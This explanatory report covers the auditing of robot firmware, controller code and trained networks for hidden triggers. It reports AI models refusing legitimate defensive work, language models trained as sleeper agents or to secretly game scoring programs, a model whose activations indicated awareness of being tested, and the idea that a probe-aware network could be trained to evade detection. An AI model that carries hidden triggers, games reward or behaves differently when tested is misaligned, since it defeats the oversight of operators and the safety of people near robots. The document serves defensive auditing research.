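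Customers get weaker results than these. With the usual safeguards, Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of the 262 versions, largely because it often refused for security reasons. It fully solved 149 of the 181 (82.3 per cent), or 57 per cent of the whole set, and none of its runs on games or firmware could be graded. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 31.5 per cent of its graded versions and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety checks can stop legitimate defensive work and plans wider access for defenders, but until an operator has that access, the strongest model may refuse the task.

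These scores also go out of date quickly. The August abstract of *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) covered five models, and the best solved 31.5 per cent. OpenAI published Astra's score of 88.0 per cent the following month.

Removing the names of functions and variables lowered the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 by between 10 and 15 per cent, but did not affect Astra's. Protection against analysis had a larger effect, cutting Fable 5.1's average from 5.33 of six tasks to 0.32, while Astra's fell by only 0.10. If a manufacturer encrypts or disguises its code, whether an agent finds anything may therefore depend on the model it uses.

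### What the rebuilding of video games shows

In autumn 2026, hobbyists used AI agents to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, work that had taken volunteer teams years. 404 Media reported in October that decomp.dev, a site for such projects, was closing because AI had ruined the community side of the work. TechSpot explained that the task suits agents because software can check the result against the original.

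In the strictest form of this check, the agent compiles its rebuilt source with the original compiler and compares the bytes. If it misreads the stopping rule and writes 13 instead of 12, the first byte is 0D instead of 0C, and the agent can identify which line to correct. It can repeat this process thousands of times without human help.

An operator could use the same method on a robot's firmware if the right compiler were available. A complete match would show that the rebuilt source contains every rule in the machine code, including any hidden ones. The new names could still be wrong, because names do not change the bytes. Someone would still have to find the hidden rule among thousands of ordinary ones, but the source would be much easier to read than the machine code, and a model checker might accept it.

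Spence and colleagues describe ProgramBench, a test in which agents write a new program that behaves like an existing one, without using a decompiler. If the existing program had a hidden rule and the testers compared only ordinary behaviour, a copy without the rule would pass, just as a robot with a hidden rule passes an ordinary acceptance test.

### Tests on firmware and controller code

No public test seems to measure how often AI agents find hidden conditions in the machine code of robots or industrial controllers. The closest is SRE-Bench, which includes three firmware programs for an invented microcontroller, each compiled in two ways. The agent has to take control of the device, which requires understanding the firmware but not finding an undisclosed rule. Astra, run without safeguards, succeeded in every attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol, run with safeguards, solved five of the six versions.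 Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) warns that results from so few programs are noisy.

Results on real devices are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found an unknown flaw in an up-to-date mobile device by reverse-engineering one of its system components. The flaw let an app that could only read text messages change or delete them. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), researchers used agents on small firmware images from real products. The agents guessed which open-source components the firmware contained, looked for flaws in their source code, and then searched the machine code for the same flaws. They could not locate flaws correctly unless people specified how to validate them, and the firmware was too long for the models to process at once. One agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records radio traffic, so that it could test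 a suspected flaw.

Research on industrial controllers is at an earlier stage. In *PLC-BinX* (2026), Jia, Duan and colleagues analysed 2,431 compiled controller programs from four platforms. Their system always identified a program's platform, but its precision was only about 51 per cent when it had to choose among 22 descriptions of what the program did. The system did not look for hidden conditions. *PLC-Bin2Src* (2026) is about matching compiled controller programs to their source files, which could help an operator who has an archive of source files but doesn't know which one the machine runs.

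The agent system in *LLMs as Firmware Experts* inspected about 2.3 times as many files as earlier agents and produced about 5.6 times as many alerts per firmware image. The usefulness of the extra alerts to an operator depends on how many are correct.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose that one program in 1,000 carries a hidden rule, and that a tool finds 49 per cent of these rules and wrongly flags 22 per cent of clean programs, rates close to those of Opus 4.6. In a million programs, the tool would find 490 of the 1,000 hidden rules and wrongly flag 219,780 of the 999,000 clean programs. About one in 450 of its alarms would be correct.

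The BinaryAudit figures from November change the result as follows:

| Tool | Rules found | Clean programs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 49% | 22% | 1 in 450 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% | 1 in 350 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, as measured | 46% | 0% | all |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, cautious estimate | 46% | 12% | 1 in 260 |

The last two rows differ so much because BinaryAudit has only eight tasks with clean programs. If GPT-5.2 Codex had about three runs on each, like Opus 4.6, it raised no alarm in about 24 runs. A tool that raises false alarms on 12 per cent of clean programs would do that about one time in 20. Grabowski and colleagues think that a practical tool needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001 per cent. At that rate, and with the 49 per cent detection rate from the example, about 98 per cent of its alarms would be right. But to show that a tool's false-alarm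 rate is this low, somebody would have to run it on about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm. The share of alarms that are right can't be calculated for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable, because Spence and colleagues did not measure false alarms on clean programs.

An alarm is more likely to be right when the operator already has a reason for suspicion. If a train stops without a mechanical fault, the chance that its software contains a lock might be one in two. With the rates from the first row, 69 per cent of alarms would then be right. An agent is therefore more useful for explaining a strange failure than for screening a fleet that works normally.

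### Testing an alarm and testing an all-clear

An operator can cope with many false alarms if each one includes a trigger, because a single run with that trigger tests the claim. Anybody could have refuted Gemini's supposed backdoor by entering a command in the setting and seeing that nothing ran. If such a test takes two minutes, a person can check 450 alarms in 15 hours, or a program can replay the triggers automatically, as in the dungeon games. The operator should require the agent to give the trigger, the expected effect and the address of the code, whereas BinaryAudit required only the address. A failed test is not always conclusive, because the agent may have found a real rule but calculated the wrong value.

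When an agent reports that it found nothing, the operator has no input to try. The report is a claim about every possible input, which only a proof can establish, and only for properties somebody has written down. In the example with one hidden rule per 1,000 programs, the tool clears 779,730 programs, of which 510 carry a rule it missed. A cleared program has about a one in 1,530 chance of carrying a rule, compared with one in 1,000 before the search.

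Repeating the search helps less than one would expect from the success rate of a single run. If each run of Opus 4.6 had an independent 49 per cent chance of success, three runs would all fail on about 13 per cent of the detection tasks. Every run failed on six of the 19 tasks, or 32 per cent, so the model tends to miss the same rules each time. Astra's repeated attempts differed more. On 69 of the 262 program versions in SRE-Bench, it produced both complete and incomplete solutions. Spence and colleagues had a grader to identify the complete ones, but did not test whether Astra could do so itself.

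## What if the rule sits in a trained network instead of written code?

An operator can't find a rule in a trained network by reading code, but they can still check the plans and movements the network produces. If they also have the weights, they can search the network for signs of a trigger. Researchers have mostly tested these search methods on language models in which they had planted the triggers themselves. Some methods did well in these tests, but none can show that a network has no hidden trigger.

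### From a spoken request to a motor command

In an example from Popular Science, someone asks a robot to bring an apple to the cutting board and cut it with a knife. A language model turns this request into six short steps, from finding the apple to cutting it, and other software carries them out. People can read such a plan, so an operator can record and check it.

A vision-language-action model turns camera pictures and an instruction into movements without producing a readable plan. OpenVLA, an open model that Moo Jin Kim and colleagues published in 2024, has about seven billion parameters. At each step it returns seven numbers, six for changes in the gripper's position and angle and one for opening or closing it. An operator can tell from these numbers how the gripper will move, but not the reason for the movement.

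According to Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers know the arithmetic of each neuron in a trained network exactly but don't understand why it all adds up to the behaviour they see. The stopping rule for the robot arm shows the difference from written code. Three neurons could carry it, each of which subtracts a number from the reading and replaces a negative result with zero:

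```
a = max(0, reading - 11)
b = max(0, reading - 12)
c = max(0, reading - 13)
stop = a - 2*b + c
```

For whole-number readings, `stop` is 1 at 12 and 0 everywhere else. At 14, for example, the sum is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. The number 12 appears among the parameters, but so do 11 and 13, and the network contains no test for equality. A person can work out what three neurons do, but in a real network each neuron combines hundreds or thousands of values, and many neurons can jointly implement one rule.

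Solvers can prove properties of small networks. Guy Katz and colleagues did this in 2017 for networks that choose turns to keep aircraft apart. Each network had only 300 neurons, while a large language model has more than a million.

At the robotics conference IROS 2026, a group from Binghamton University showed that a trigger word planted in a planning model can make a robot's plan end in a harmful action. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a group member, says in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one from a third party. A manufacturer that does this may not know about the rule either.

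### Checking each step of the plan

The Binghamton group also built a checker. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, use a second language model to judge the plan before the robot carries it out. The checker looks for the payload and ignores the trigger, so the operator needs neither the planner's weights nor any idea of what might set off the rule. It works like this:

1. It removes every object that the plan doesn't use from the description of the room.
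2. It gives the judging model the next action, the valid actions, the current state of the remaining objects and everything the robot has done so far. The model answers "malicious" or "not malicious".
3. If the answer is "malicious", the robot stops, and the planner can try again under tighter constraints.
4. Otherwise, another call to a language model updates the description, for example to record that a cup now contains bleach. The checker then returns to step 2 for the next action.

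The record of earlier steps is there because harm can depend on context. Throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot put somebody's medicine in it a few steps earlier.

To test the checker, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 harmless plans from a simulator of household work. They made harmful versions by inserting 91 behaviours they had written by hand, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave and switching it on. In the hardest versions, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method that shows the judging model the whole plan and the whole room at once.

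| Judging model | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Alarms that are right, whole plan | Alarms that are right, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With these three models, checking each step caught no more harmful plans and raised many more false alarms. The models flagged actions that were pointless, such as turning on a light after switching off another, or wasteful, such as throwing away clean towels. Three other models caught fewer harmful plans when they saw the whole plan at once: 78.7 per cent for LLaMA 3.3, 53.2 per cent for Mixtral and 50.7 per cent for Phi-4. PROTEA raised these shares substantially, even for the hardest plans. All six models had the most trouble with the loss of important items, such as keys,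 wallets and phones.

Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, calls the checker "reasonably accurate". That is fair for catching harmful plans, but the false alarms could make it hard to use. If half the plans in the test were harmful, the Grok-3-mini results imply that PROTEA flagged about 43 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 7 per cent for the simpler method. At those rates, in a home where one plan in 1,000 is harmful, about one in 450 of PROTEA's alarms would be correct, compared with one in 77 for the simpler method. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be more accurate.

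The operator has to trust the judging model. If one company supplied both that model and the planner, both could carry the same trigger, so it makes sense to get the judging model from a different source, as Wheeler did with his second compiler. A payload in the movement network would also get past the judging model, because the plan would still read "put the cup on the table" while the arm slammed it down. Separate limits on force and speed would help in that case.

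### Linear probes on activations

To look inside a network, the operator needs its weights and a way to record its activations, which are the numbers its neurons produce for a particular input. A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it as a direction in a space where each neuron is one dimension. An auditor can build one in three steps:

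1. Give the model pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as "yes" and "no" as answers to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous.
2. Average the activations for each answer and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, w.
3. For each new input with activations h, calculate the score w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

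In an invented example with three neurons, the averages are (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) for "yes" and (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) for "no", so w is the difference, (0.8, 0, 0.2). An ordinary request with activations (0.2, 0.7, 0.3) scores 0.22. A request that contains the trigger might have activations (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) and score 0.74, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate the two.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried probes of this kind on "sleeper agents", language models they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes achieved an AUROC above 99 per cent, even when built from general questions unrelated to the trigger. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

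Even an AUROC of 99 per cent allows many false alarms. If the scores of ordinary and triggered inputs follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that catches about 83 per cent of triggered inputs also flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. A robot that makes 1,000 decisions a day would then raise about ten false alarms daily.

A probe also reacts only when the trigger is present, so it has to run all the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that someone who knows the probe could train a network to avoid it, and that other model families may not show the same pattern.

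Detecting the trigger does not give the operator a way to disable it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models by pushing their activations along a direction built from Anthropic's general questions. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but an operator who already knew the trigger would have little need for the method.

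### Dictionaries of internal features

A probe needs a question to start from. A feature dictionary is meant to list everything the network represents, so that an auditor can search the list for something odd. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations h as a sum:

```
h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ
```

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature for the current input. There are usually many more features than neurons, but training keeps almost all strengths at zero for any one input. The auditor looks at the inputs that activate a feature, names it (for example, "French text"), then sets its strength to zero to see whether the network behaves differently.

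*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, applies this to language models with one and eight billion parameters. A planted trigger made the models continue an English text in French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the output language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch to French or German, and adding some of them caused the switch without the trigger.

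The features therefore form a chain from trigger to payload, much like the one an analyst traces through firmware from a sensor to a motor. But the researchers knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it. An operator who doesn't know the trigger would have to pick out the same features from a list of many thousands.

The dictionaries are also less reliable than they first seemed. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and a feature named "God" could respond to any vaguely religious text or to something unrelated. In practical tasks such as lie detection, dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods.

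### Whether single neurons can be read

Researchers turned to dictionaries because they thought single neurons mixed unrelated concepts. In an early image model, InceptionV1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could explain them, and the median score was 0. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

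Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire helped establish this view and now rejects it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that people misread the evidence. For instance, the neuron for cats and cars responds to V shapes, which also explains why it responds to foxes and V-shaped flames. A neuron's two poles are the positive and negative sides of its activations. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

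Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in 2023, but thezvi's *I Can See Everything* points out that the two figures don't measure the same thing. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model from 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. Cammarata warns that the share depends on how far one counts weak activations and on what one accepts as a single meaning.

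Other groups have found similar evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as dictionary features. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires on unrelated prompts, about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the last of the four Gospels, but adds the name "John" each time. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

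The older observation about inputs still holds despite this result, and an auditor looking for a trigger cares about the inputs. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times reports his other objection, that even someone who understands much of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might have a harmful effect only in combination with one for socks.

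The second objection seems more serious for hidden rules. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 of these neurons each, or about 1.6 million in total. If 2 to 4 per cent of the poles are unexplained, that is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. The neurons also form about 1.3 trillion pairs.

Average results also reveal little about rare rules. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. But losing a rule that acts on one input in a million would hardly change the average error. The paper acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role for tornadoes.

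Neurons may be more useful for comparing two versions of a network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. Many robot models start from a public language or vision model, which could serve as a reference copy. As with firmware, the comparison doesn't reveal hidden behaviours that were already in the original.

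### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

In 2026, Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a method for finding a trigger when the auditor knows neither the trigger nor its payload. Language models tend to memorise some of their training data, including the examples that planted the trigger, so the scanner has the model generate a lot of text without a real prompt and collects the pieces that recur. It then inserts each piece into ordinary prompts. A likely trigger makes the output unusually uniform and changes how the model's attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, treats the words around it. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signs.

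The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models that gave one fixed response and in five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would also flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

The approach depends on the trigger appearing in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test did not cover the rest of the scanner, but it suggests that a trigger without fixed wording is much harder to recover.

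But the scanner can expose the rule without finding the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off the planted behaviour and that their position in the prompt made little difference. But someone could train a model not to respond to near misses, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the scanner might then fail.

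A robot's trigger could also be an object in front of its camera, which a search through text won't find. In 2019, Bolun Wang and colleagues proposed Neural Cleanse, a method for finding triggers in networks that sort pictures into categories. For each category, it calculates the smallest patch that would make the network put any picture in that category. If one category needs a much smaller patch than the others, the patch may be a planted trigger. A movement model has no short list of categories, so an auditor would first have to decide which movements to test.

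In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a network can plant a trigger that no efficient test of the network's inputs and outputs will find. They also proved that in one simple type of network, even someone who has the weights can't find the trigger, if a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. This second result does not cover the large networks that robots use. In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove a trigger's effect without detecting the trigger, but only if the task has a suitable mathematical structure.

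### Blind audits of models with planted behaviour

All these tools are easier to use when the auditor knows what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditors who didn't know. They trained a language model to secretly aim for high scores from the scoring programs used in training, even where those programs were wrong. For example, the model had learned that the programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams had three days to investigate the model without being told its aim.

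Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and they found it using feature dictionaries, searches of the data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, failed. An operator whose robot runs its network on the manufacturer's servers is in the same position as the fourth team.

One model and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and does not reveal it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with various tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write many different prompts for the model being tested. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent.

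The agent had much more success with models that had learned their behaviour from written documents than with models that had learned it from demonstrations. Models that had been better trained not to confess were also harder to audit. Every model in the set has a hidden behaviour, so the test can't measure how often an agent would report one in a model that has none.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that puts activations into ordinary language. One model is trained to describe the activations, and another to recover them from the description. The closer the recovered activations are to the originals, the more information the description must have contained. Agents with this tool did better on an automated audit test than agents without it, and they could succeed even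 without the suspect model's training data. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods.

They also used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was in a test, although its answers did not mention this. An auditor would want to detect such a state in a robot, because Volkswagen's rule depended on recognising emissions tests.

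### What researchers have found inside robot action models

Research on the networks that move robots is at an earlier stage. Hong Lu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on OpenVLA's activations while it picked up and placed objects in a simulator. In most layers, the probes identified the state of the objects and of the robot's action with more than 90 per cent accuracy. An auditor could compare the probes' output with the camera images and look for mismatches.

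Bear Häon and colleagues (2025) studied OpenVLA and another open model, π0. They found internal directions connected with ideas such as speed, and strengthening these directions changed the robot's movements, both in simulation and on a real arm. This shows that some of what these directions represent affects the motors, which a probe alone can't establish.

Neither group was looking for a planted trigger. Xueyang Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed with BadVLA that action models can carry one with almost no effect on their normal work. The trigger also survived further training on new tasks, so retraining a bought model for a particular job may not remove it. Researchers could test whether probes or dictionaries detect such triggers by running a blind audit on action models, half of them without a trigger, and counting both the false alarms and the correct detections.

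## What could interpretability methods add to the audit of control code?

Interpretability methods can help an operator explain a hidden rule that has already acted. They are much worse at finding one that has not, because most of them describe what a machine usually does. Many of them come from research on trained networks, but three also work on ordinary control code: intervention, attribution and readable substitutes. To compare them, take an invented controller for a robot arm:

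```c
speed = 100 - 2 * force;
if (button || force >= 50) speed = 0;
if (job == code)           speed = 0;
```

Here `force` is the force on the wrist in whole newtons, `button` is the emergency stop, and `job` is a 32-bit number that the factory's scheduling computer sends with each task. The speed is a percentage of the maximum. The manual describes the first two lines but not the third, which stops the arm during one particular job. The controller stores that job's number, 3,000,000,012, as `code` in its configuration data.

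### Intervention: changing one value at a time

An auditor who intervenes changes one value, keeps the rest fixed and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the arm has stopped during that job, with the button released and a force of 10 newtons. The auditor replays the same inputs with one change each time:

| Change | Speed |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Force lowered to 5 newtons | 0 |
| Job number raised by 1 | 80 |
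| Job number lowered by 1 | 80 |
| `code` changed to 7 | 80 |

The stop depends on the job number and the stored code, not on the force. The table also shows that this is not an ordinary limit, because the arm restarts whether the job number goes up or down. If the arm had stopped at a 50-newton limit, only a lower force would restart it.

During any other job, the same experiment reveals almost nothing. If the arm is working on job 5 and the auditor changes `code` to 7, the speed stays at 80, so the stored value looks unused. Only changing it to 5 would stop the arm. The auditor could find that value by copying each current input into each stored value in turn. With 20 inputs and 1,000 stored values, this takes 20,000 runs, or 20 seconds at 1,000 runs a second. This idea is untested, and it would miss a rule whose trigger is written in the code itself or calculated from several values.

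Programmers were using interventions to find faults long before the current work on neural networks. *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2002) compares a run that fails with one that succeeds. A debugger stops both at the same point and lists the values that differ. An algorithm then copies some of these values from the failing run into the successful one, lets it continue and checks whether it now fails. The algorithm repeatedly splits the list to narrow down the cause. For 1,000 differing values, this takes about 10 tests if every test gives a clear result, and about a million in the theoretical worst case, where nearly every test ends in an unrelated failure.

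These unrelated failures occur because values depend on one another. In Zeller's example, one of the differing values is a memory address. Copying it alone would crash the program, because an address from one run means little in the other. Copying a robot's checksums or timestamps alone could cause similar failures.

The team that unlocked the Polish trains intervened in much the same way by hand. The method has therefore worked on deployed machines, but in this case the trains had already stopped.

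An operator who can't change values inside a machine can still change its surroundings. For this case, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, define a set of inputs as a cause of a failure if changing those inputs alone would have prevented it and changing only some of them would not have. Each input also gets a score of 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest such change that involves it. For the stopped arm, the job number scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the force and the button score 0.

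They tested the method on cars with neural controllers in two driving simulators. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the collision, so an older yes-or-no score ranked all five equally. The new scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.90, and the top three obstacles were the ones that could reproduce the crash by themselves. In *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) also consider timing, searching for small, precisely timed changes to the inputs that would have prevented a failure.

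Researchers have also intervened on a controller's commands. *Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) divided a controller's two inputs, position and velocity, into 252 cells and identified the commands in 153 of them as the cause of a failure. Replacing those commands made the system work. That is enough for a repair, but flagging 61 per cent of the cells does little to narrow the search for a single condition. Like the other methods, this one needs a failure to start from.

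### Attribution: from a command back to its inputs

Attribution traces a command back to the inputs that produced it. For networks, the usual tool is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. In the arm's first line, one more newton lowers the speed by 2, so the gradient for `force` is −2.

*Neutaint* (2019), which uses a neural network to find the parts of an input that affect a program's output, distinguishes this sensitivity from an input's contribution to the result. At 10 newtons, the sensitivity is still −2, but the force has lowered the speed by 20 in total. An auditor needs the sensitivity to predict the effect of a small change and the contribution to explain the arm's actual speed.

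Ordinary programs are full of comparisons and whole-number operations, which have no gradient in the strict sense. *Fine Grained Dataflow Tracking with Proximal Gradients* (Ryan, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that approximates gradients by trying up to five nearby values for each operation and measuring the change. If a program calculates y = 8a + b/8, ordinary data-flow tracing shows only that a and b both affect y, whereas the gradients show that a has 64 times as much effect as b. On seven real programs, the tool was on average 20 per cent better than the best tracing tool on a score that counts both missed connections and false ones. The researchers also used it to find 22 bugs.

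Tracing data through the code is cruder than computing gradients, but it is better for finding a hidden trigger. If the arm is working on job 5, jobs 6 to 10 would give the same speed, so the gradient for `job` is zero, and an auditor who ranked the inputs by influence would put the job number last. Whatever the current job is, tracing shows that the job number reaches a comparison that can stop the arm.

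Once the arm has stopped, an auditor can trace the cause exactly in written code, without gradients. *Diagnosing Violations of State-based Specifications in iCFTL* (2025) describes a way to identify the points in a program that contributed to a variable's value when the program breaks its specification. In the arm's code, the third line is the last to change `speed`, and the auditor can read its condition.

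### Decision trees as readable substitutes

The third method replaces the controller with something simpler that behaves in nearly the same way. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that lead to an action. An auditor who watched the arm at work might arrive at this one:

```
button pressed?
    yes: stop
    no:  force >= 50?
             yes: stop
             no:  speed = 100 - 2 * force
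```

A person can read this tree in seconds, and a solver can prove that it stops the arm only when somebody has pressed the button or the force has reached 50 newtons. The proof holds for the tree but not for the controller, because the tree lacks the controller's rule about the job number.

For trained networks, the best-known way to build such a tree is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced. It works as follows:

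1. The network controls a simulated machine, while the tool records each situation and the network's action.
2. The tool fits a tree to these records. Situations in which a wrong action would be costly get more weight.
3. The tree takes over the controls and gets into new situations, partly through its own mistakes. The tool records what the network would have done in each.
4. The tool adds these records to the earlier ones and fits a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

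The trees ranged from 3 nodes (counting both questions and final actions) for balancing a pole on a moving cart to 9,757 for controlling a simulated running robot. A simplified version of the video game Pong took 31 nodes, and the Atari version took 769.

The 31-node tree played perfectly in test games, but a solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree and proved, in under five seconds, that the corrected tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, but they note that they cannot know whether it has others. The proof is about the tree, so an auditor can rely on it only if the tree replaces the network in the machine, as they intended.

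Large trees are also hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot follow the deep trees that VIPER produces. Researchers have since looked for more compact forms, as in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) and *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025).

However, a smaller tree can be worse for an audit. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that crosses a hillside to reach a repair site and sometimes slides downhill. An exact tree for its controller has 33 nodes. The paper's tool cuts this to 21 by using information about the model, for example by leaving out positions that the robot never reaches. It then cuts the tree to five nodes by dropping branches that matter only with very small probability.

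The tool guarantees that the chance of reaching the site changes by no more than 0.001. A rule that acts once in four billion cases would change it by far less, so the tool could drop the rule and still meet its guarantee. Kinská and colleagues warn that leaving out one crucial case can make a controller incorrect.

A tree can also differ from the network in everyday behaviour. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree that balances a pole can apply only a few levels of force, so it holds the pole less steadily than the network does.

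Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, investigated how much we can learn about a network from a proof about a decision tree that imitates it. They turned the networks that controlled simulated drones into trees with about 1,800 questions each. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 per cent of 20,000 new situations. A model checker then calculated that five drones controlled by these trees would collide in 0.3 per cent of missions.

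If the tree and the network disagree on a share ε of decisions, and a mission has H decisions, the network's collision probability is at most:

```
p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H × ε
           = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021
           ≈ 4.2
```

No probability can exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing, and Farooq and Iqbal call it "vacuous". It would guarantee a collision rate below their limit of 1 per cent only if the tree and the network disagreed no more than about once in 29,000 decisions. They relied instead on simulation, where the networks collided in 0.2 per cent of 10,000 missions, close to the figure for the trees. This is good evidence for missions like the ones they simulated, with random starting positions, but they acknowledge that it does not cover unusual or hostile ones.

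### A million samples and one trigger

Agreement on random samples is weak evidence that a controller has no rare hidden rule. If an auditor compares the tree with the arm's controller on a million random job numbers, the chance that the trigger is among them is 1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296, or about 0.023 per cent. The auditor would therefore see perfect agreement 99.977 per cent of the time, even though the controller has a hidden rule.

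More samples help slowly:

| Random job numbers | Chance of including the trigger | Time at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.023% | 17 minutes |
| 1 billion | 21% | 12 days |
| 4.29 billion | 63% | 50 days |
| 12.9 billion | 95% | 149 days |

A million agreements do support the weaker claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the tree and the controller differ on fewer than three inputs in a million. But there are so many possible job numbers that about 12,900 of them could still cause a different action.

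The odds are probably worse in practice. An auditor who records the arm's normal work sees only the job numbers the factory uses. Even if the trigger is among the samples, a program that builds trees may treat one odd case in a million as noise.

### Exact comparison of code, approximate explanation of networks

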